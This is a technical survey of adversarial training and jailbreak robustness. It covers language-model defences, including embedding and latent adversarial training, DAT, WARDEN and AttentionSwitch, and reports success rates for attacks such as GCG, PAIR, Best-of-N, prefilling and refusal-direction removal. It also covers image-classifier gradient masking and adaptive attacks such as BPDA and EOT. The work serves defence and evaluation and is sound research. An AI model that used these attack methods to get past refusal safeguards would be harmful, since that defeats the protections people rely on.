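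Latent adversarial training concentrated about 74% of the variance in two components, compared with 54% in the original model. The refusal direction from the latent-trained model was the most effective for attacking all three models. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a more concentrated representation lets an attacker more accurately estimate the direction to remove.

The paper concludes that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to attacks using its own refusal direction. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is too small to establish this, since the confidence intervals overlap. The attack on the latent-trained model was also stronger, and the model did better when attacked with the original model's refusal direction than with its own. The experiment does show that latent adversarial training gave no useful protection against an attacker who computes a new direction from the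 trained model, while embedding-space training nearly doubled the share of requests refused.

This attack removed the same average direction from the activations for every prompt, and it was not gradient-directed. PGD could fit a different perturbation to each prompt, so the refusal rates in the table may overstate how well these models would resist it.

### Why embedding perturbations transfer to text

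Embedding-space training, also called continuous adversarial training, perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. It can protect against text attacks, even though an attacker can only choose among actual tokens, because replacing a token also moves its embedding. If the distance between the old and new embeddings is smaller than the training budget, the perturbations allowed in training include that replacement. A model that behaves correctly everywhere within the budget therefore also behaves correctly after the replacement.

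Training budgets are often too small for this argument to cover every possible token. A mathematical analysis from 2026 explains why training can still transfer in a simplified case. It uses linear transformers, which omit the nonlinear step in a normal transformer's attention. These models learn in-context linear regression, where they predict the output for a new input from example inputs and outputs in the prompt. The analysis gives an upper bound on the trained model's error under attack that falls as the embedding budget used in training grows.

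The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches changes in different directions. Suppose an input change of length 1 becomes an embedding change of length 3. Training against embedding changes of up to 0.6 then covers input changes of up to 0.2 in that direction. If the stretch is 1.5, the same training covers input changes of up to 0.4. Adding a term based on these singular values to the training objective gave real language models a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and remaining useful.

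Embedding perturbations help less when an attack rewrites the whole request. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat after refusal training with embedding perturbations alone, and graded the replies in two ways.

| Attack | Original, HarmBench grader | Trained, HarmBench grader | Original, StrongReject grader | Trained, StrongReject grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 41.7% | 8.0% | 16.8% | 1.9% |
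| Many-shot with GCG | 94.9% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 59.4% | 14.6% | 27.7% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 3.0% |

Training cut GCG's success rate to about a fifth but PAIR's only to slightly less than half, as measured by the HarmBench grader. This would fit if training mainly protects against prompts close to the original wording, because PAIR can change every word and the length of the prompt. The difference between the two attacks is much smaller under the StrongReject grader, so it is uncertain how much less training protects against PAIR.

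MixAT, which Csaba Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the problem by combining discrete and continuous attacks in training. The discrete attacks supply real text that may be far from the original request, and the continuous ones explore the nearby embeddings with little compute. Generating the text makes this more compute-intensive than perturbing embeddings alone, but it doesn't require a full GCG search for every example.

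### Measuring the coverage of real jailbreaks

A defence trained on one kind of jailbreak can fail on others. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing defence called AlphaSteer on GCG prompts for Mistral-7B. The model's replies had an average harmfulness score of 8.8% for GCG, but 32.3% for five other kinds of attack. They therefore developed a defence that uses no jailbreak prompts in training and instead simulates the activations that jailbreaks might produce.

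The defence leaves the language model's weights alone. A small separate network f gives every activation a score, which is higher for activations that lead to refusals. When a prompt arrives, the defence computes the gradient of that score and moves the activation uphill in 20 small steps:

h ← h + η · ∇f(h)

This method resembles projected gradient descent (PGD), except that the defender runs it and aims for a refusal. It should leave the activations of harmless prompts unchanged, so training makes the gradient close to zero around them.

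Training alternates between two stages. In the first, an optimiser searches for 512 directions that, when added to the activations of a harmful prompt at an early layer, cause a large and consistent change at a later layer. A penalty keeps the directions different from one another. The search also favours directions that lead to activations where the gradient of f is small, because the defence would barely move those activations. In the second stage, f learns to have a large gradient there, so the next search has to find other activations where the gradient is small.

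Many of the directions found in this way break refusals even before any adversarial search. For a typical harmful prompt, 148 of 512 directions (29%) did so on Llama-3-8B, 185 (36%) on Qwen-2.5-7B and 267 (52%) on Mistral-7B. These shares are far above the roughly 5% that Korznikov and colleagues found for random vectors, though the models, perturbation sizes and graders differed.

To see whether the simulated activations resemble real jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues defined a measure called subspace coverage. For each kind of attack, they collected activations from real jailbreak prompts and found the ten perpendicular directions along which these varied most. If P is the projection onto those ten directions, the coverage of a simulated activation h is

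‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖²

An activation's score is the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace. An activation of length 10 whose projection onto the subspace has length 6 scores 0.36. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.002. The coverage of an attack family is the average score of the 20 simulated activations that score highest for it.

Chen and colleagues tracked this measure during training on Llama-3-8B, with and without the adversarial part of the search. Without it, coverage stayed low, rising only slightly, and the defence improved slowly before levelling off. With it, coverage rose quickly for all six kinds of attack, and jailbreaks became much less successful. They also tried a targeted search for activations that make the model begin with a fixed compliant phrase, but coverage then rose for only a few kinds of attack and soon levelled off.

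The choice of targets may explain why Chen and colleagues' targeted result seems to conflict with Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that targeted perturbations work better than untargeted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues pair each prompt with its own full harmful reply, which gives the attacker many goals. Chen and colleagues use one fixed opening for every prompt, so the search may keep finding similar activations.

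This ablation supports the idea that aiming the search at the defence's current weaknesses widens the defence's coverage. It doesn't compare gradient-directed perturbations with random ones, because even the non-adversarial version uses an optimiser to find directions that strongly affect the model, which are very different from random draws. Random vectors might give even lower coverage, but Chen and colleagues did not test them.

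Subspace coverage is also a limited measure, because a simulated activation scores highly if it lies in the subspace, even if it is far from every real jailbreak. Twenty nearly identical activations along one of the ten directions could score close to 1 and leave the other nine untested. Chen and colleagues describe coverage as a proxy, not proof of what causes the robustness. The better evidence is that the defence works on real attacks. The table shows the average harmfulness score over six kinds of jailbreak, and how often each model refused harmless questions that sound harmful.

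| Model | Defence | Jailbreak score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 14.93% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | latent adversarial training | 5.05% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chen and colleagues | 4.01% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 59.72% | 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | latent adversarial training | 6.70% | 32.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues | 5.26% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 33.27% | 4.6% |
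| Qwen-2.5-7B | latent adversarial training | 5.82% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Chen and colleagues | 4.46% | 23.3% |

The new defence stops jailbreaks only slightly better than latent adversarial training. Its main advantage is that models using it refuse fewer harmless questions, although they still refuse far more than an undefended model.

Chen and colleagues also tested gradient-guided attackers who know about the defence, using Mistral-7B. GCG scored 63.3% on the undefended model and 7.1% on the defended one when the attacker ignored the defence. The score rose to 12.6% when the attacker ran GCG on the defended model, and to 15.5% when the attacker also searched for suffixes that put the activations where the gradient of f is small. Knowing about the defence roughly doubled the score, but it was still about three quarters lower than on the undefended model. Both attackers could change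 only the text. An attacker with the model's weights could instead perturb activations after the steering step, where this defence no longer corrects them.

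## Which attacks fall outside what adversarial training covers?

Adversarial training with a strong inner search protects a model against the kind of perturbation used in training, on inputs similar to the training data. Protection is much weaker against other kinds of perturbation and on unfamiliar inputs. One CIFAR-10 network kept 71% accuracy under the L-infinity attack used in its training but only 16% under an L1-bounded attack. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3-8B model resisted most gradient-guided suffixes but complied with 94% of harmful requests when attackers used prompts from a different kind of language model.

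### A different norm

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to an image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, which is enough to take seven of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values from zero to full brightness. Their L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets every value change, but each by less than 2% of the full range. Changing every value by the full 4/255 gives a total absolute change of about 48, six times the L1 budget.

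The same network architecture was trained against each attack separately and against both together. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

| Trained against | Clean images | L-infinity | L1 | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
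| both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| both, higher loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A linear model shows how protection in one norm can create a weakness in another. Replacing the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with (1, 0, 0, 0) halves the damage from an L-infinity attack but doubles the damage from an L1 attack, because the strongest L1 attack changes only the input with the largest weight.

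Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some tasks no classifier can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks. In their example, one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features each lean slightly towards it. An L1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature, and a tiny L-infinity perturbation can make all the weak features lean the other way. A positive example after the L-infinity attack therefore looks the same as a negative example after the L1 attack, with a positive strong feature and weak features that lean negative. A classifier that gets one of them right gets the other wrong, so its accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%.

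The conflict is much milder on CIFAR-10. A network trained on both attacks could at best match the weaker of the two specialised networks, which scored 66.2% on its own attack. The best combined network reached 61.1%, about five percentage points short. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train on several norms, suggests that random restarts might lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures, but Tramèr and Boneh list 20 restarts for the main attacks on CIFAR-10.

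On MNIST, gradient masking made L-infinity training appear to protect against L2 attacks. A network trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 kept 78% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget, but only 14% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to filters in the network's first layer that output zero until a pixel's value passes a threshold of 0.3. Most of an MNIST image is black, so these filters start out inactive and have a gradient of zero. An L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but can't use the gradient to find which ones. Training on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together also produced gradient masking, and the best network correctly classified only 52.4% of images under all three attacks.

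### Rotations, weather and larger budgets

Rotating an image by a few degrees changes most of its pixels by far more than any usual perturbation budget allows. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker try rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity perturbations remained correct under both this attack and the L-infinity attack for only 8.7% of images. Its reported average over the two attacks implies an accuracy of about 9% under rotations and shifts alone, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. Training on both attacks raised the share of images classified correctly under both to 65.7%.

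An attacker can also mix rotations with L-infinity perturbations, for example by using half of the allowed amount of each. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST the same mixture lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. In a linear model, splitting the budget between two norms gives a weighted average of the damage from each, which can't exceed the larger of the two. That argument doesn't apply to rotations, because they move features to new positions instead of adding to them.

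Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested a wider range of changes on 100 classes of ImageNet in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Their six attacks use gradients to choose the pattern of simulated fog, the direction and intensity of snowflakes, the texture of Gabor noise, changes to an image's JPEG encoding, an elastic warp of the image, or an L1 perturbation. Random versions of the new attacks barely affected the classifiers. Light snow with optimised flakes caused more errors than heavy random snowfall, so the gap between random and gradient-directed changes extends beyond pixel noise.

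Each network was scored against each attack at six strengths. A score of 100 means the network did as well as the best networks trained on that attack. Budgets in the table are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, budget 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
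| L-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Training on L-infinity perturbations helps against unforeseen attacks, but only up to a point. Raising the perturbation budget in training from 4 to 16 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the average score on unforeseen attacks by almost five. Testing only L-infinity attacks would have missed that decline. L2 training transferred better, although it didn't improve the score against fog. Adding L-infinity attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and gained 0.2 points.

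The L-infinity column also shows that a small training budget covers little. Its six test strengths run from 1 to 32 levels, and the network trained at a budget of 1 scored about half as much as the one trained at 16. A weak test attack can hide such failures. One network trained on L2 perturbations seemed to resist small elastic warps, but larger ones showed that its robustness had not transferred.

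Training on one kind of change can make a network worse against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* that training on large elastic warps raised accuracy against those warps but lowered it against the other four attacks they tried.

Methods that do not run an attack during training gave smaller gains on unforeseen attacks. AugMix, which randomly mixes several altered versions of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy by about one percentage point, but the model's L-infinity score was still only 6.1.

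These networks are small by current standards. The 2024 vision transformer trained on about a billion web images beat the previous ImageNet robustness records for L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, so more data and a larger network can improve robustness under several norms at once. Those records don't measure robustness to rotations or weather.

Training on many attacks also requires more computation. Tramèr and Boneh's method runs a separate attack for each kind of perturbation, so computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds. The two combined CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set but classified only about 60% of test images correctly under both attacks. Much of the test error therefore comes from poor generalisation.

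### Images far from the training data

An attacker can stay within the training norm and budget and still succeed by starting from an image unlike the training data. Huan Zhang and colleagues found in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) that adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable on test images farther from the training data, with distance measured in the network's internal features.

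Their blind-spot attack first changes the contrast and brightness of the whole image:

x′ = αx + β

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, black becomes dark grey and white becomes light grey. The digit is still easy to read, and the network still classifies it correctly. The attacker then searches for an ordinary small perturbation of the grey image. On MNIST, this succeeds much more often than perturbing the original.

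The threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found probably explain part of this. An attack must use the entire L-infinity budget of 0.3 to raise a black background pixel to the threshold. After the change in brightness, the pixel starts at 0.15, so the attack needs only half the budget. The network's defence depends on pixels being almost exactly black or white, as they were in the training images.

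Training on grey digits would close this gap, but there are many other ways to make an unusual image. Huan Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem is harder for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the training images cover a much smaller share of possible images. They found that networks with certified robustness also have blind spots, because developers optimise the certificates on a limited training set.

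### Why robust learning needs more data

A robust classifier can need many more training examples than one that is merely accurate. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example is

x = yθ + noise

where the label y is +1 or −1, θ is an unknown list of d numbers, and the noise on each number is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose every entry of θ is +1 or −1. A natural way to learn is to multiply each training example by its label and use the average as the weights w. With n examples, each weight equals the correct value plus an error of typical size σ/√n.

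These errors mostly cancel on clean inputs, when the classifier adds up its thousands of terms. But an L-infinity attacker moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the errors don't cancel in that sum.

With d = 3,072 and σ = 5, a classifier trained on a single example has an error rate of about 1.5% on clean inputs. But its weights have an average absolute value of about 4.1, when the correct value is 1. Each feature adds about 1 to the score on average, and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can subtract about 2 per feature, so the classifier misclassifies about 99% of attacked inputs. Averaging 14 examples lowers the weights' average absolute value to about 1.35. The attacker can then subtract only about 0.68 per feature, and the error rate under attack falls to about 1.6%.

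So the robust version of this task needs about 14 times as much data. Schmidt and colleagues showed that if σ grows as the fourth root of d, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, while robust accuracy needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d. No learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The result depends on the data, though. For a similar task with black-or-white pixels, they showed that a classifier can avoid needing the extra examples by applying a threshold to each pixel, as networks do on MNIST.

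Real photographs don't follow either model, but the large gains from extra training images on CIFAR-10 fit the idea that robust learning needs more data.

### Harmful requests in new wording

Similarly, an adversarially trained language model may refuse a request with an optimised suffix but comply when someone rephrases the request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to small, fixed sets of training prompts. The inner search finds the worst perturbation near each prompt, so training doesn't cover requests with very different wording.

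Distributional adversarial training (DAT) creates new wordings of prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes a reply to a given prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so a developer can give it a reply and have it write the prompt.

1. Take a compliant reply to a harmful request from a benchmark.
2. Generate 1,000 prompts that could lead to that reply.
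3. Try them on the model that needs protection and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers.
4. Run adversarial training on the embeddings of those prompts, with a refusal as the correct answer.

Hu and colleagues trained on 1,600 generated prompts and tested on 100 requests from another benchmark. Best-of-N makes 1,000 random changes to the spelling, capitals and letter order of each request. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. The last column counts a request as broken if any attack worked, including repeated sampling of the original request. CAT is adversarial training on embeddings with a fixed set of prompts.

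| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B, generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
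| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% |

The two parts of DAT cover different attacks, so a model needs both to resist inpainting and Best-of-N. Training on generated prompts without perturbing their embeddings worked against inpainting, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. On Llama-3-8B, embedding perturbations stopped Best-of-N completely, even with a fixed set of prompts, but did very little against inpainting. On Qwen2.5-14B, Best-of-N still succeeded on 11% of requests after the same training.

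The choice of training prompts also matters. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, training on 16 generated prompts per request instead of 1 cut the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts resulted in a 61% success rate, higher than training on a single effective prompt.

Almost all of DAT's advantage comes from the inpainting attack, which uses the same generation method as DAT's training data. Against GCG and PAIR, MixAT does about as well as DAT or slightly better on Llama-3-8B. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with past-tense requests and translations but don't report testing either, so it is unclear how well DAT covers rewordings that a diffusion model would rarely produce. They prove that the training loss would be a good estimate of the true loss if the generator were close enough to the real distribution of harmful prompts, but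 they don't measure how close their generator is.

DAT also makes models more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. Llama-3-8B's compliance rate on such questions fell from 66% to 46%, about the same as with CAT or MixAT. Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 75% to 46%, compared with 54% for CAT.

### More weight on hard examples

Developers can also get more out of the prompts they already have. Adversarial training normally minimises the average loss over the attacked examples, so a few that still break the model may have little influence. WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives those examples more weight. The weight of example i is proportional to

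exp(Lᵢ / τ)

where Lᵢ is its loss under attack and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on hard examples. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, ordinary averaging gives the last one 25% of the weight. With τ = 10 it gets 31%, and with τ = 1 it gets 87%. In the version that usually worked best, an optimiser chooses τ again for each batch.

WARDEN reduced attack success most where the original method had blocked the fewest attacks. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44% to 21% for CAPO, which trains on embedding perturbations with a preference-based loss, and from 10% to about 6% for CAT. On Zephyr-7B, it cut CAPO's rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Some of that improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds. The tests used 40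 harmful requests, so differences of a few points amount to only a few successful attacks.

Concentrating too heavily on hard examples made the model less robust again, probably because a few prompts then dominated the training. Reweighting also can't add a wording that the training set lacks. The WARDEN paper acknowledges that its method doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that differ substantially from those used in training.

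### Transfer from plain harmful requests

A defence from November 2026 seems to contradict the idea that developers need varied training attacks. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. The defended models rejected 96.44% of harmful prompts, averaged over five language models and nine kinds of attack. When the 15 harmful examples were split equally among plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, the models rejected 96.58%.

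AttentionSwitch doesn't change the model's weights. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and learns when to strengthen or weaken each one's output. Training uses no gradient-directed perturbations, so the results aren't evidence about adversarial training itself. They do show that protection can extend well beyond the training prompts, probably because the models can already refuse harmful requests and many jailbreaks work by suppressing that same refusal behavior. Yu and colleagues found such a shared effect when they compared activations from four kinds of jailbreak.

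The undefended models already rejected about 71% of the prompts used to measure the 96%, so many of the attacks were weak to begin with. A model can also reject nearly all attacks by refusing most requests, including harmless ones. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples from the mixed set also rejected 96% of attacks, but they answered only 25% of harmless requests. With plain-request training, AttentionSwitch still answered 98.5%.

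The main tests also used attacks that didn't take the defence into account. In a separate experiment with the same plain-request training, Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five models.

| Attack | Undefended models | Defended, attack not adapted | Defended, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
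| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

On average, adapting the attack roughly tripled its success rate against the defence, although it still succeeded much less often than on the undefended models. Results varied widely between models. On DeepSeek-7B, adapted GCG succeeded on 28.5% of requests, compared with 41.7% without the defence.

These adapted attacks are a fair test against an attacker who can only send prompts, the threat model Obidov and colleagues chose. Obidov and colleagues didn't test perturbations of the activations. They also didn't test prompts generated by a diffusion model, which broke most of the adversarially trained models in Hu and colleagues' study. An attacker with a copy of the weights could also run the model without the scaling.

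## How can a tester tell whether a defence covers gradient-based attacks?

A tester can disprove a claim of robustness by finding a perturbation that fools the network, but an attack that finds none may just be weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports 62% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 defence under AutoAttack but only 11% under attacks designed for that defence. A tester therefore has to adapt the attacks to the defence and check that they work properly before treating their failure as evidence of robustness.

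### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when an attacker can no longer use a model's gradients to find perturbations that would still fool it. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest of ten levels before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. But a change that crosses a rounding threshold still reaches the classifier, which may be as vulnerable as before.

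Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative (such as rounding) or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at prediction time. The attacker computes a gradient for one set of choices, but the model then makes different ones.
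- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs many rounds of computation, for instance to clean up the image first. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the rounds. Forty rounds with a slope of 0.5 shrink the gradient by a factor of about a trillion, and forty with a slope of 2 enlarge it by as much.

Masking can also develop during training without any such component, as in catastrophic overfitting.

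Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially, within the original papers' budgets. The table lists the cases with a directly comparable earlier figure.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under a suitable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
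| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Another defence, which randomly switches off neurons, also fell to 0% accuracy. Its developers had tested it only with a one-step attack. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

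Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combining it with adversarial training gave 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network did not learn to resist strong attacks.

### Getting a usable gradient

If one step of a defence has no useful derivative, an attacker can substitute a similar function that has one. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence cleans the image with a function g and then applies a classifier f. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

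∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker still runs the real g when computing the model's answer, and uses the substitute only for the gradient. Using the substitute for both was much less effective or didn't work at all. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tests classifiers that compress an image before labelling it. One compression model did well against attacks using gradients computed through the compressor but failed against substitute gradients and black-box attacks. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. That is better evidence of robustness than keeping its accuracy under plain PGD, though a stronger attack could still succeed.

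For a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over k draws of the randomness at every step:

gradient ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(fᵣ(x), y)

where fᵣ is the model with random choices r. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The random error shrinks as 1/√k, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. Ten draws were enough for the defence that switches off neurons.

Averaging also works on deterministic networks whose loss is very jagged. In k-Winners-Take-All networks, each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) averaged over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

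A good gradient doesn't help if the attack has the wrong objective. Another defence in the same study rejects images whose class scores change too much when it adds noise. PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label, which the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that gave an image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class. Combined with averaging, this attack caused a misclassification and evaded the detector every time, although the defence's original paper had reported a 71.4% detection rate.

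When a defence runs an optimisation loop, an attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Another option is a transfer attack, which reuses perturbations found on a similar model with better gradients. It works best if the two models are nearly identical, for example if the attacker removes just the component that masks the gradient. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

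Gradient-free attacks change the input, query the model, and keep changes that help. They get around many kinds of gradient masking, but randomness can defeat them too. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added noise to a network's output probabilities. An attacker with the weights overcame the noise by averaging a few gradients. Attacks that estimated slopes from pairs of queries did much worse, even with averaging, because they divide a noisy difference in loss by a very small distance. If the loss at each point carries noise of 0.01 and the points are 0.002 apart, the error in the slope is about 7.

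### Checking the attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks for finding broken attacks. Most compare two attacks when the tester knows in advance which should be stronger.

A tester can compare a gradient attack with random search, using perturbations of the same size. Random perturbations usually do far less damage than gradient-directed ones, so if random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses, the gradient is probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. Random search can also succeed because a randomised defence sometimes fails by chance. Tramèr and colleagues cut an MNIST defence's accuracy below 50% with a few thousand random trials, mainly because the defence's scores varied so much from one run to the next.

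More steps should not weaken an attack. PGD could in principle stop after its first step, so if it does worse than FGSM, it has probably become stuck. The tester should also check whether doubling the number of steps raises the success rate. If it does, the attack hasn't converged. On CIFAR-10, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but the original tests of k-Winners-Take-All used only 20 to 40.

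A larger perturbation budget should never lower an attack's success rate, because it includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. With an unlimited budget, the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network that failed this check because the success rate of a PGD variant didn't rise steadily with the budget. Other networks in the study gave zero gradients because their output probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values.

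White-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box ones, and the tester should compare them image by image. Two attacks that each fool 40% of images have the same average success rate, but if they fool no images in common, the true robust accuracy is at most 20%. Images that only the gradient-free attack can fool are a sign of gradient masking.

If a defence uses randomness, the attack should succeed when the tester fixes the random choices. If it still fails, something else is wrong with the attack.

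A tester can also try the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced the final layer of the defended network and retrained it so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack code from the defence's original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

Errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' study reported perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget, because the code measured each stage's change from the output of the previous stage. They now save the perturbed images and use a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and the model's answers.

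Passing every check doesn't establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all, and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

### What AutoAttack covers

Many published evaluations used PGD with badly chosen settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, created AutoAttack so that developers would not have to choose any. It runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

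1. APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
2. APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The second loss fixes a common cause of masking. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when the model is nearly certain, and a developer can make any classifier nearly certain by multiplying its scores by a large number, which doesn't change its answers. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) cancels the multiplication:

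DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves this loss at −0.5, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient disappears.

One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, 35.8% under Square Attack, and 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced accuracy more than the first gradient attack did, and Carlini and colleagues describe this as a warning sign. For 48 of 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 of them the gap was more than ten percentage points.

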